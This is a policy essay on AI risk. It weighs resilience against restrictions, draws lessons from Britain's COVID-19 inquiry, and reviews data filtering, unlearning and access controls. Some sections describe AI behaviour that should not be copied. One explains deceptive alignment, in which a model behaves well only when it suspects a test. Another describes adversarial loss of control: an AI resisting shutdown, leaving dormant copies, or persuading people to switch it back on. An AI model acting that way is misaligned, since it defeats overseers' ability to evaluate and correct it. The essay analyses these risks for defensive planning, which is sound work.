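*Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) finds that risk analysis and resilience suit unknown threats about equally well, although some people favour resilience because they think nobody can analyse a threat without knowing what it is. People rarely know nothing at all about a threat, and both approaches can use what little they know. A government that is unsure about AI therefore has no general reason to prefer either approach and has to look at the particular harm.

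### Four hard cases

| Harm | Would people notice and trace it in time? | Could society recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware wave | Usually, because attackers demand payment | Mostly, if victims have backups |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably, but perhaps after it has spread | Uncertain, and not for those who die |
| Slow erosion of institutions | Often not | Easier early than late |
| AI system that hides its aims | Perhaps not until it acts | Depends on its abilities and what it controls |

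Resilience works best against ransomware, because victims can restore their files and other organisations can learn from the attack. Recovery would be harder if thousands of organisations needed the same few repair specialists at once, and a patient's death during the disruption could not be undone.

An engineered pandemic would be fairly easy to notice, since doctors would see the patients, but the first people to fall ill could infect others before anyone understood what was happening. Preparation therefore has to come before the first attack, and governments can practise some of it during natural outbreaks.

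Gradual social harms are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They think that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as rising inequality, a weaker press and declining trust are far more important than sudden catastrophes. But they acknowledge that these harms can be very hard to trace. When a car fails, investigators can usually identify the fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers. By contrast, researchers still dispute how much harm social media causes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, and they recommend gathering evidence early.

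Evidence of harm may not be enough to stop it. Bostrom describes a type of vulnerability in which each person gains a little from an action that does serious damage when many people take it. He thinks a gain of less than 1% of annual income might persuade half the world's population to take such an action. If AI erodes institutions in this way, people could understand the harm and still have a reason to continue.

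### AI systems that may recognise a test

Of the four cases, the hardest to detect is an AI system that behaves well while people are checking it and pursues other aims later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Evaluators look for it by giving a model chances to misbehave and recording what it does, but this works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use. Detecting these signs makes good test results harder to interpret, though it does not by itself show that the model has hidden aims.

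Suppose, as a worst case with invented numbers, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only 40 trials can reveal the problem. The chance that evaluators see no misbehaviour is then 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the model never suspected a test, that chance would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

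If a model suspects it is being tested as often when working for customers as it does during tests, its good behaviour in tests may carry over. Test results are less reliable if the model suspects a test more often during tests than with customers, and a more capable model may be better at telling the two settings apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem. They accept that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but point out that developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its internal workings. They also expect advances in AI to improve the detection of deception. How much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much developers spend on interpretability, the study of those internal workings. Interpretability could be useful even when a model's behaviour in tests is uninformative.

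The AI Futures Project supports similar controls while AI is close to human ability, because they buy time to find better solutions, but it doubts they would work against a much more capable AI. Ordinary cybersecurity relies on assumptions that usually hold: a spam filter is not secretly working for the attacker, criminals spend only limited resources on any one victim, and they cannot overthrow the legal system that protects their victims. An adversarial superintelligence could violate all of these. The project compares the problem to espionage, where an agency needs good computer security but also has to make sure its own staff are not enemy spies.

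A serious objection to relying on layers of defence is that one ability could defeat two of them. An AI system that could deceive its evaluators might also be able to mislead the people responding to an incident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the layers' failure probabilities, and the result is small only if each layer still has a good chance of working after the others have failed.

### Planning for a loss of control

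Toner leaves AI takeover out of her strategy, but she thinks some restrictions may work better against it than against terrorism. For example, security features built into AI chips might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) argues that societies can build resilience even to loss of control. It uses a definition from Bengio and colleagues, under which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. No response plan would help if control could not be regained, but preparation can make recovery possible, though still very costly, in some cases where it otherwise would not be.

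Gruetzemacher would do this with safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superintelligent system could not overcome, so people would not have to outsmart it. Robots might stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that nobody could override through a network.

When a loss of control is still recoverable, the right response depends on its cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, could separate the systems and let people restart them after an investigation. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately resists. People would have to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep them in place until they had confirmed the threat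 was gone.

| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Shutdown of power and production |

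Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes using a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Stored food, spare medical supplies and backup power would reduce the damage from the measures. They would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and the credible threat of one might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover.

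This part of the plan is useful whatever happens with AI, because food reserves and backup power help in other disasters. The rest is much less certain. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence, and an AI system might still persuade a person to switch something back on. An adversarial system could also leave dormant copies of itself that restart when people lift the restrictions. Nobody has yet listed all the safeguards the plan needs, and it is unclear which organisation could.

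Gruetzemacher also does not cover how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, but maintains that the response should still function if detection works poorly. That leaves much of the legibility problem unsolved. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage, but nobody has an equally clear measure of an AI system's hidden aims. Detection is hardest for what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", because there may be no sudden event to trigger a circuit breaker. In slow capture, people depend on AI more each year and gradually lose the skills and institutions they would need to control it.

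### Whether AI has to earn trust first

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the dangerous situation should rarely arise, because organisations will not let an AI system make consequential decisions until it has handled less important ones reliably. They imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before anyone put it in charge of a factory. If a system still failed, financial controls, safety regulations and other downstream defences would limit the damage.

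This answer is good for systems that misunderstand instructions, because their mistakes show up early, but it is weaker for a system that hides its aims, because such a system could perform well in every minor job.

Organisations also vary in how much proof they demand. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their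 institutions. It also describes how a large social media platform released an untested update of its AI model Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". The harm was highly visible, but millions of people went on using Grok after its return.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that controls imposed in advance fail too when nobody can foresee the risk. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that precaution and risk analysis suit AI poorly, because the dangers are hard to identify before people use a system.

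The Hugging Face breach of 2026 gives both sides some support. OpenAI's agents caused real harm during a test that was meant to be safe, before any customer had trusted them with important work. But OpenAI's attempt to anticipate the danger by isolating the agents also failed, and Hugging Face's own defences stopped them.

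## What COVID-19 showed about societal resilience

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how well societies cope with a fast-spreading harm that they failed to prevent. The World Health Organization estimates that about 14.8 million more people died than normal in 2020 and 2021. But most essential services kept running, and scientists had vaccines ready within a year.

Britain's experience is unusually well documented because a public inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, had published seven reports by November 2026. The table shows how long some steps took there.

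| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From having a reliable test to realising how far the virus had spread | January to 13 March 2020 | About two months |
| From advice to stay at home to a compulsory lockdown | 16 to 23 March 2020 | One week |
| From starting a large drug trial to finding a drug that saved lives | March to June 2020 | Three months |
| From the virus's published genome to an authorised vaccine | 11 January to 2 December 2020 | Just under 11 months |
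| From the first vaccination to one dose for 87% of adults in England | December 2020 to July 2021 | Seven months |
| From the first lockdown to a new national preparedness strategy | March 2020 to March 2026 | Six years |

The medical steps were much faster than normal. The two-month delay at the start did disproportionate damage because infections were multiplying throughout.

### Detection and decision

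Britain had a COVID-19 test but could not use it widely. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports that laboratories lacked coordinated capacity, so the country temporarily stopped widespread community testing by March 2020. Officials then had little data on how the virus was spreading. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* adds that the health department gave misleading assurances and that many people believed Britain was well prepared.

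The UK's Covid inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no emergency meetings that month, and government activity slowed during a school holiday.

The inquiry concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier. It cited modelling in which this reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Humpherson (2026), writing for the statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected that the inquiry had made the figure sound too certain. The model also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week, so the reduction was not due to the earlier compulsory lockdown alone. Humpherson did not dispute the inquiry's conclusion about timing.

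The inquiry also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The UK government repeated the mistake that autumn. Despite warnings, it imposed weak restrictions in England, then a second national lockdown in November. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that a policy of restriction will keep growing more intrusive. Britain's experience shows that a government can also end up with drastic restrictions because it prepared too little and acted too late.

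### Supplies and care homes

Britain had a stockpile of protective equipment, but it was too small and poorly managed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) found that officials had never tested their emergency purchasing plans in a pandemic exercise, and that the country relied too heavily on suppliers in China. Governments across the UK bought about £15 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Officials also set up a priority lane that tended to favour suppliers with government connections. The inquiry blamed this on a lack of readiness, not bad intentions.

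Exercises help only if someone acts on the results. *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026) recounts that a 2016 exercise identified social care as a particular concern, but officials had not finished carrying out its recommendations when the virus arrived. Until mid-April 2020, no policy required hospitals to test patients before discharging them to care homes. The inquiry counted more than 43,000 care home deaths involving COVID-19 by July 2022.

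The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that restrictions on visits, which were meant to protect care home residents, did them "immense" harm, as Marsden (2026) reports in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*. Hospitals did only slightly better. The Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) says that healthcare systems "came close to collapse".

### Vaccines and drugs

Hallett writes in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to develop. She attributes the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development in 2020 partly to decades of earlier research, including work on mRNA technology for cancer vaccines. Governments also funded many candidates before anyone knew which would work, and regulators sped up their reviews. Scientists might not have produced a vaccine so quickly for a threat they had studied less.

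Hallett cites an estimate that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England, and more than 25,000 in Scotland, by March 2023. Worldwide estimates vary widely. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million when they used excess deaths to allow for under-reporting. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024. These estimates depend heavily on how many people the virus would have infected and killed without vaccines, which nobody could observe.

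Doctors had a useful drug much sooner. A large British trial called RECOVERY tested existing medicines on hospital patients and found that dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory, reduced deaths. Hallett reports an estimate that by March 2021 the drug had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide.

By the time Britain authorised its first vaccine, governments had reported about 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide. WHO later estimated about 4.5 million excess deaths for 2020 and more than 10 million for 2021. The second year was deadlier despite the vaccines, partly because many countries could not get enough doses and the virus had spread further.

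### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

In October 2019 NTI and its partners published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for an outbreak. It ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with lower scores.

Early studies found that countries with higher preparedness scores had more COVID-19 deaths, but the pattern changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the UK. The correlation between score and death rate went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021, which means that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates at first but lower ones later.

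Simple comparisons of COVID-19 deaths make well-prepared countries look worse than they should, because these countries tend to count deaths more completely and have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that, after adjusting for missing data and age, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths. Before the adjustment, it was associated with about 3% more deaths, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

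Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made a similar correction for 183 countries. They calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the US death rate from COVID-19 in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country being studied. The denominator is therefore the number of deaths the country would have had at US rates, so a ratio of 2 means it had twice that many. After adjustment for income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

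This result depends on which estimate of excess deaths is right. When Ledesma and colleagues used figures from WHO or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. Some of the researchers also work for NTI, which helps produce the index.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, however, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. It adjusted for more differences between countries, including climate and altitude. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason the findings conflict. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. The index may partly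 measure how rich and well run a country is.

The most consistent results concern the index's "risk environment" category, which covers conditions such as government effectiveness and inequality. It was the only category that still predicted fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the other mortality estimates. Jang and colleagues also found it important, along with early detection. The United States ranked only 30th in this category among 57 high-income countries, and 40 of them had lower mortality ratios than it did. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, mixed messages and rules that delayed testing.

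### Trust and cooperation

Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted their government, and especially each other, had fewer infections. Their model predicts that there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide if trust in government everywhere had been at least as high as in Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if the same had been true of trust between people. These figures assume that trust caused the difference in infections, which may instead reflect something else about high-trust countries. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

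Britain's COVID-19 inquiry found that the simple "Stay At Home" message persuaded most people to comply in the first lockdown, though it also discouraged some from seeking medical help. Later rules were complicated and differed between the four nations of the UK, and reports that ministers and advisers had broken them damaged public confidence. Vaccine uptake was lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities, where the inquiry found that distrust of authority played a significant part. People also needed financial or practical support to isolate, and many did not get enough.

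### Acting before the evidence is in

In the Bloomberg Opinion column *Bill Gates Is Really Worried About the Coronavirus. Here's Why*, published on 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the case numbers. Some scientists estimated that cases were doubling every seven days, a rate at which 1,000 cases become 256,000 in eight weeks. "Base-raters" asked how often such a disaster had happened before. Major pandemics had recently been rare, and the SARS and Ebola outbreaks had largely petered out.

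Cowen did not say which group was right, though he admitted that his concerns were rising. He noted that forecasting research often favours base rates over expert opinion, but that base rates had hidden the danger of the 2008 financial crisis.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use Cowen's contrast to argue against Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of speculative risk. They recall people saying in early 2020 that there was "no evidence" the virus would cause a pandemic, because predicting one still required assumptions. They think governments should have acted on their best guess, since a dangerous virus had already escaped containment in a closely connected world. They anticipate the objection that they chose a scare that came true rather than one that did not, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. They reply that they ask only for sensible judgement under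 uncertainty, including weighing risks against benefits.

How much certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. If a measure costs C and would prevent harm worth B in a pandemic, it is worth taking when the probability of a pandemic, p, satisfies:

p > C / B

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra laboratory capacity costs 1 and would prevent 50 in harm if a pandemic came. It is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 2%, so people who forecast from base rates and put the chance at 5% should agree to buy it with people who extrapolate growth and put the chance at 60%. If a lockdown costs 25 and would prevent the same harm, the threshold is 50%, and the two groups would disagree. For the same reason, Britain did not need to settle which forecast was right in February 2020 before expanding its testing.

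The comparison with AI is strongest where growth can be measured. AISI has tracked the growth in the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, so growthers have data relevant to cyberattacks, although greater ability does not translate directly into more damage. Nobody has comparable data for AI takeover. Growthers in 2020 could also point to earlier pandemics to show that the worst case was possible. COVID-19 is therefore a good argument for early, inexpensive preparation, but a weaker one for costly restrictions based on a danger that has no precedent.

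### Preparedness since the pandemic

Britain published a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026. In July, the inquiry called this progress but said there was more to do, and made 11 further recommendations about supplies. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) provides a dashboard of their implementation, which could make it harder for officials to leave work unfinished, as they did after the 2016 exercise.

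International progress has been mixed. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a mission to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The World Bank launched a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines to later negotiations.

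In August 2025, the American health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Two of the first three COVID-19 vaccines authorised in Britain used mRNA. The United States then left WHO in January 2026. Its stricter policy on DNA orders would not help produce a vaccine if a pandemic began. Hallett warned that Britain must not let the capabilities it had in 2020 "wither". The American cuts show how quickly a government can give up such capabilities once the emergency has passed.

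### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that organisations may not be ready to use a defence when it becomes available. Britain had a COVID-19 test but too few laboratories to process it, much as many organisations in 2017 had a Windows fix they had not installed. Governments preparing for AI-enabled attacks should therefore fund the people and systems that will deliver a defence, including in places that officials tend to overlook. Small hospitals and water utilities could easily be neglected in a cyberattack, as care homes were in the pandemic.

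Gandhi and colleagues propose scoring countries' resilience to AI, but such a score could mislead as the preparedness index did. A country can have excellent laboratories and plans and still fail because its leaders hesitate or its agencies disagree. The score would be more useful if it recorded whether the country fixed the problems that exercises revealed.

Vaccine speed is a less reliable guide, because attackers can change their methods once a defence is in place. The coronavirus also changed, but through mutations that no one chose. The Omicron variant of late 2021 spread much more easily than earlier variants but was less severe. The inquiry judged that the consequences would have been "disastrous" if it had been as severe as its predecessors. Attackers would not leave severity to chance, and they could look for gaps in a society's defences.

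Recovery from COVID-19 is weak evidence that society could recover from something much worse. The virus killed roughly 1% or fewer of the people it infected, so most nurses, drivers and power workers could keep working. Even so, British healthcare barely coped. An engineered pathogen that killed a much larger share might keep those workers at home, and the services that made recovery possible could fail.

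New Zealand's pandemic response is one encouraging example of using a restriction to gain time. The country closed its border in March 2020, kept the virus largely out, and vaccinated most of its people before reopening in 2022. It had one of the lowest mortality ratios in the study by Ledesma and colleagues. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that preparedness scores predicted deaths outside islands but had no meaningful relationship to deaths on islands, where border control may have mattered more than anything the index measured. The border closure resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, except that New Zealand could enforce it alone, while no single government could keep out an open-weight model.

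## Narrow restrictions within a resilience strategy

New Zealand's border closure was a severe restriction that served resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan also allow for some restrictions on AI. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three features of an extraordinary government intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for that harm (such as toolmakers and their customers), and it bypasses normal lawmaking.

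A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider a precautionary measure harder to justify if a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk.

| Their position | Measures |
|---|---|
| Accept | Transparency rules, audits, legal protection for safety researchers, DNA order screening, tracking of dangerous materials |
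| Tolerate | Export controls on chips, voluntary testing before release, short-term limits on access to advanced models |
| Reject | Licensing regimes for model releases, bans on open weights, government approval of every new model |

The marks alone do not explain this sorting. Kapoor and Narayanan support DNA screening even though it acts before any harm occurs and burdens suppliers and researchers who have done nothing wrong. They presumably think the burden is small and the protection worthwhile. The marks indicate how much justification a restriction needs, but a government still has to decide whether the restriction has enough.

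### Thompson's case for stronger powers

Thompson accepts much of their account of AI's economic effects. In May 2026 he noted that American unemployment was still below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable to automation. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks what happens if AI turns out not to be normal. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". A model that can write its own code, however, might build a better model, which might build a better one still. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%.

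According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson also argues that AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. He concludes that the government must be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan object that he does not say which restrictions he wants.

Thompson is right that narrow restrictions work only against dangers that someone has already recognised. A developer cannot remove the training material behind an ability that nobody foresaw. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to write a law saying which models are too dangerous to sell, unless officials may refuse any model they are unsure about. Unexpected abilities are a better argument for testing models before release than for a general power to ban models.

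### Marginal risk as a test

In 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and others proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. An analyst identifies a threat, estimates how serious it would be without the model, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could cope with the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

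#### A cyber case

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers already have fuzzers and other free tools for finding software flaws, so a model that only found more flaws might not help them much.

In AISI's tests, Astra carried out a whole attack. If no published model could match it, releasing an equivalent would greatly increase what attackers could do. Hospitals and water utilities would need time to respond, which would justify delaying the release. The case for delay would weaken once another developer published a similar model, because a second release would add little.

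#### A biological case

In biology, the baseline is what a novice could do using the internet. Anthropic ran a small trial against this baseline before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

Someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no benefit.

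The laboratory trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that practical skill limits attackers. But both trials used models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. A small increase in the chance of success also matters more when the harm is enormous:

marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here p₀ is the probability of a successful attack without the model, p₁ is the probability with it, and H is the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten million people from 0.01% to 0.02%. The model would then add an expected 1,000 deaths a year, but even a large trial could not detect such a small change in probability. Kapoor and Narayanan distrust probabilities of this kind, so their test is hardest to apply where the potential harm is greatest.

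The result also depends on the baseline. If each of ten successive open models raised attackers' success rate by 5% over the previous one, each increase would be small, but together they would raise the rate by 63%. An analyst therefore also needs to compare new models with what was available at a fixed earlier date, or with what current defences can withstand.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

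A developer can use software to find documents about hazardous biology and leave them out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about hazardous biology but showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

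Filtering training data suits open-weight models because the protection does not depend on a provider monitoring their use. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering resisted deliberate attempts to restore the restricted knowledge more than ten times as well as existing safeguards added after training did. They still recommended combining it with other defences.

Anthropic reported a similar experiment that month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving its useful abilities. However, a larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

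Filtering mainly hurts people with a legitimate need for the missing knowledge, and most other users would notice no difference. A vaccine researcher may get worse answers, and to restore the knowledge for her, the developer would have to train a second model or give her access to another one. Filtering is harder to justify in cybersecurity, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to protect their own software.

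### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning, which costs less than retraining the model. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues used it to reduce a small model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only one percentage point.

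Unlearning can hide knowledge without destroying it. In 2025 Zora Che and colleagues tested leading unlearning methods and found that someone with the weights could quickly restore the lost abilities. Unlearning may still help with a hosted model, whose provider keeps the weights private, but it is weak protection for an open-weight one.

Igor Shilov and colleagues (December 2025) developed a more durable method, which confines knowledge of a subject to one part of a model during training so that the part can be deleted later. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as with the method from 2024. They tested this on a very small model, using ordinary biology in place of dangerous material, so it may not work as well on frontier models. If it does, a developer could keep an intact copy for approved researchers, who would lose less than they would from filtering.

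Goemans and colleagues give a broader reason not to rely on either technique. Both act on the model, so they protect less as more of an AI system's ability comes from what people add after training.

### Controlled access to biological data and tools

Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. If some pathogen data would be especially useful for designing something dangerous, a government could restrict that data without restricting general-purpose AI.

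In February 2026, researchers proposed such a system in the journal *Science*, with five levels of protection for biological data. Most data would stay public. To use the most sensitive data, scientists would have to identify themselves, show a legitimate purpose and work in a secure computing environment. Many researchers already accept similar conditions when they use patients' genetic records.

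Some developers of biological models have set limits themselves. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of DNA released in February 2025, it excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from the training data. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses, but this also made it less useful to virologists. Later research found that the exclusion gave only partial protection.

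Such precautions are rare. Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that only 3% of the 375 biological models it had surveyed had any safeguards. That September, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological AI tools and placed 13 in the highest category of concern, including eight that were fully open. Controlled access would help most with new tools and data, because copies of published ones are already circulating.

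The burden would fall hardest on small laboratories in poorer countries, which may be unable to vouch for their staff or pay for secure computing as a large university can. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in a US–China dialogue on AI, warns in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that broad restrictions could widen global gaps in technology. Slow approvals would also be dangerous during an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need data quickly, so the system would need an emergency exception.

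### Identity checks for advanced cyber features

A provider can reserve advanced hacking features for security professionals whose identity it has checked. In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its programme for vetted defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos 5, which even its general business customers could not use, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

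Identity checks turn away many honest people for each attacker they stop, because attackers are a small minority of applicants. Suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers, and the check rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of everyone else. It would stop 90 attackers but turn away 4,995 honest applicants, about 55 for each attacker stopped. Freelancers and volunteers who maintain open-source software may find it hardest to prove who they are and what they do. A quick appeal would help them, as would a second way to qualify, such as a record of reporting software flaws responsibly.

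People who do not apply are also worse off if the safeguards block their harmless requests. Anthropic's tests in early 2025 suggest that narrow safeguards can add few such refusals. Classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons reduced the success rate of attempted jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%. A new version in January 2026 was much cheaper to run and refused about one harmless request in 2,000. Hacking is harder to screen for because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions, and the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June blocked more routine programming.

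Honest users lose more if a provider hides its restrictions. A researcher who does not know about a restriction may assume the model's poor answers are its best, and so not request an exemption or choose another model. The Stimson Center recounts that AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users over safeguards meant to prevent distillation. On 11 June 2026 the company apologised and made the safeguards visible.

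### Delayed release

Delaying a release restricts legitimate users the least in the long run, because they eventually get the whole model. In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss, the second time for further safety tests. It published the weights on 5 August.

To measure marginal risk, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and used them to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated as high-risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI treated these findings as a reason to release the model.

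The tests were a sensible use of a delay, because a developer can still change its mind before publication. But OpenAI both designed the tests and decided how much added risk was acceptable.

### Whether a principled line exists

Supporters of resilience are most likely to disagree about filtering and unlearning. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list removing dual-use capabilities through "forgetting" techniques as an example of nonproliferation. They say that such measures, "with limited exceptions", weaken resilience and make AI more dangerous in the long run, but do not name the exceptions.

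Their main reason does not fit this example well. They argue that nonproliferation leads developers to build systems with more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources. That could happen if a chatbot needed someone's private data to judge whether a request was malicious. But a model does not gain any of these powers by never having learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Their better objection is that removing information from a model lets the developer decide what every later user may learn from it, including people with good reasons to know. They also point out that information about biological weapons is already widely available online, so this is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. But researchers can test this claim about marginal risk by comparing novices who use filtered and unfiltered models. If novices are no less capable with the filtered model, the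 filter is useless, but if they are much less capable, the unfiltered model was adding something that the internet did not.

One defensible approach is to restrict hazardous knowledge that few people need but preserve general abilities that many people use to protect themselves. This would allow filtering out a small body of dangerous virology, especially since nobody can repair a population the way a supplier patches software. It would rule out removing a model's ability to find software flaws, because that would deprive many defenders of it. In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant in the dialogue, similarly wants governments to prevent the most catastrophic uses of AI while avoiding comprehensive denial of the technology.

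It is not always clear which capabilities governments should restrict. Protein-design tools help far more people develop medicines than weapons, and automated hacking could become destructive enough to justify more than a delay. Governments would have to review their decisions as capabilities and defences change. Narrow limits also need to cover enough developers to work. In the opening essay of the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious people look for the least restricted model in either the United States or China. He proposes that the two countries agree on common safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological uses.

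### Whether narrow limits widen

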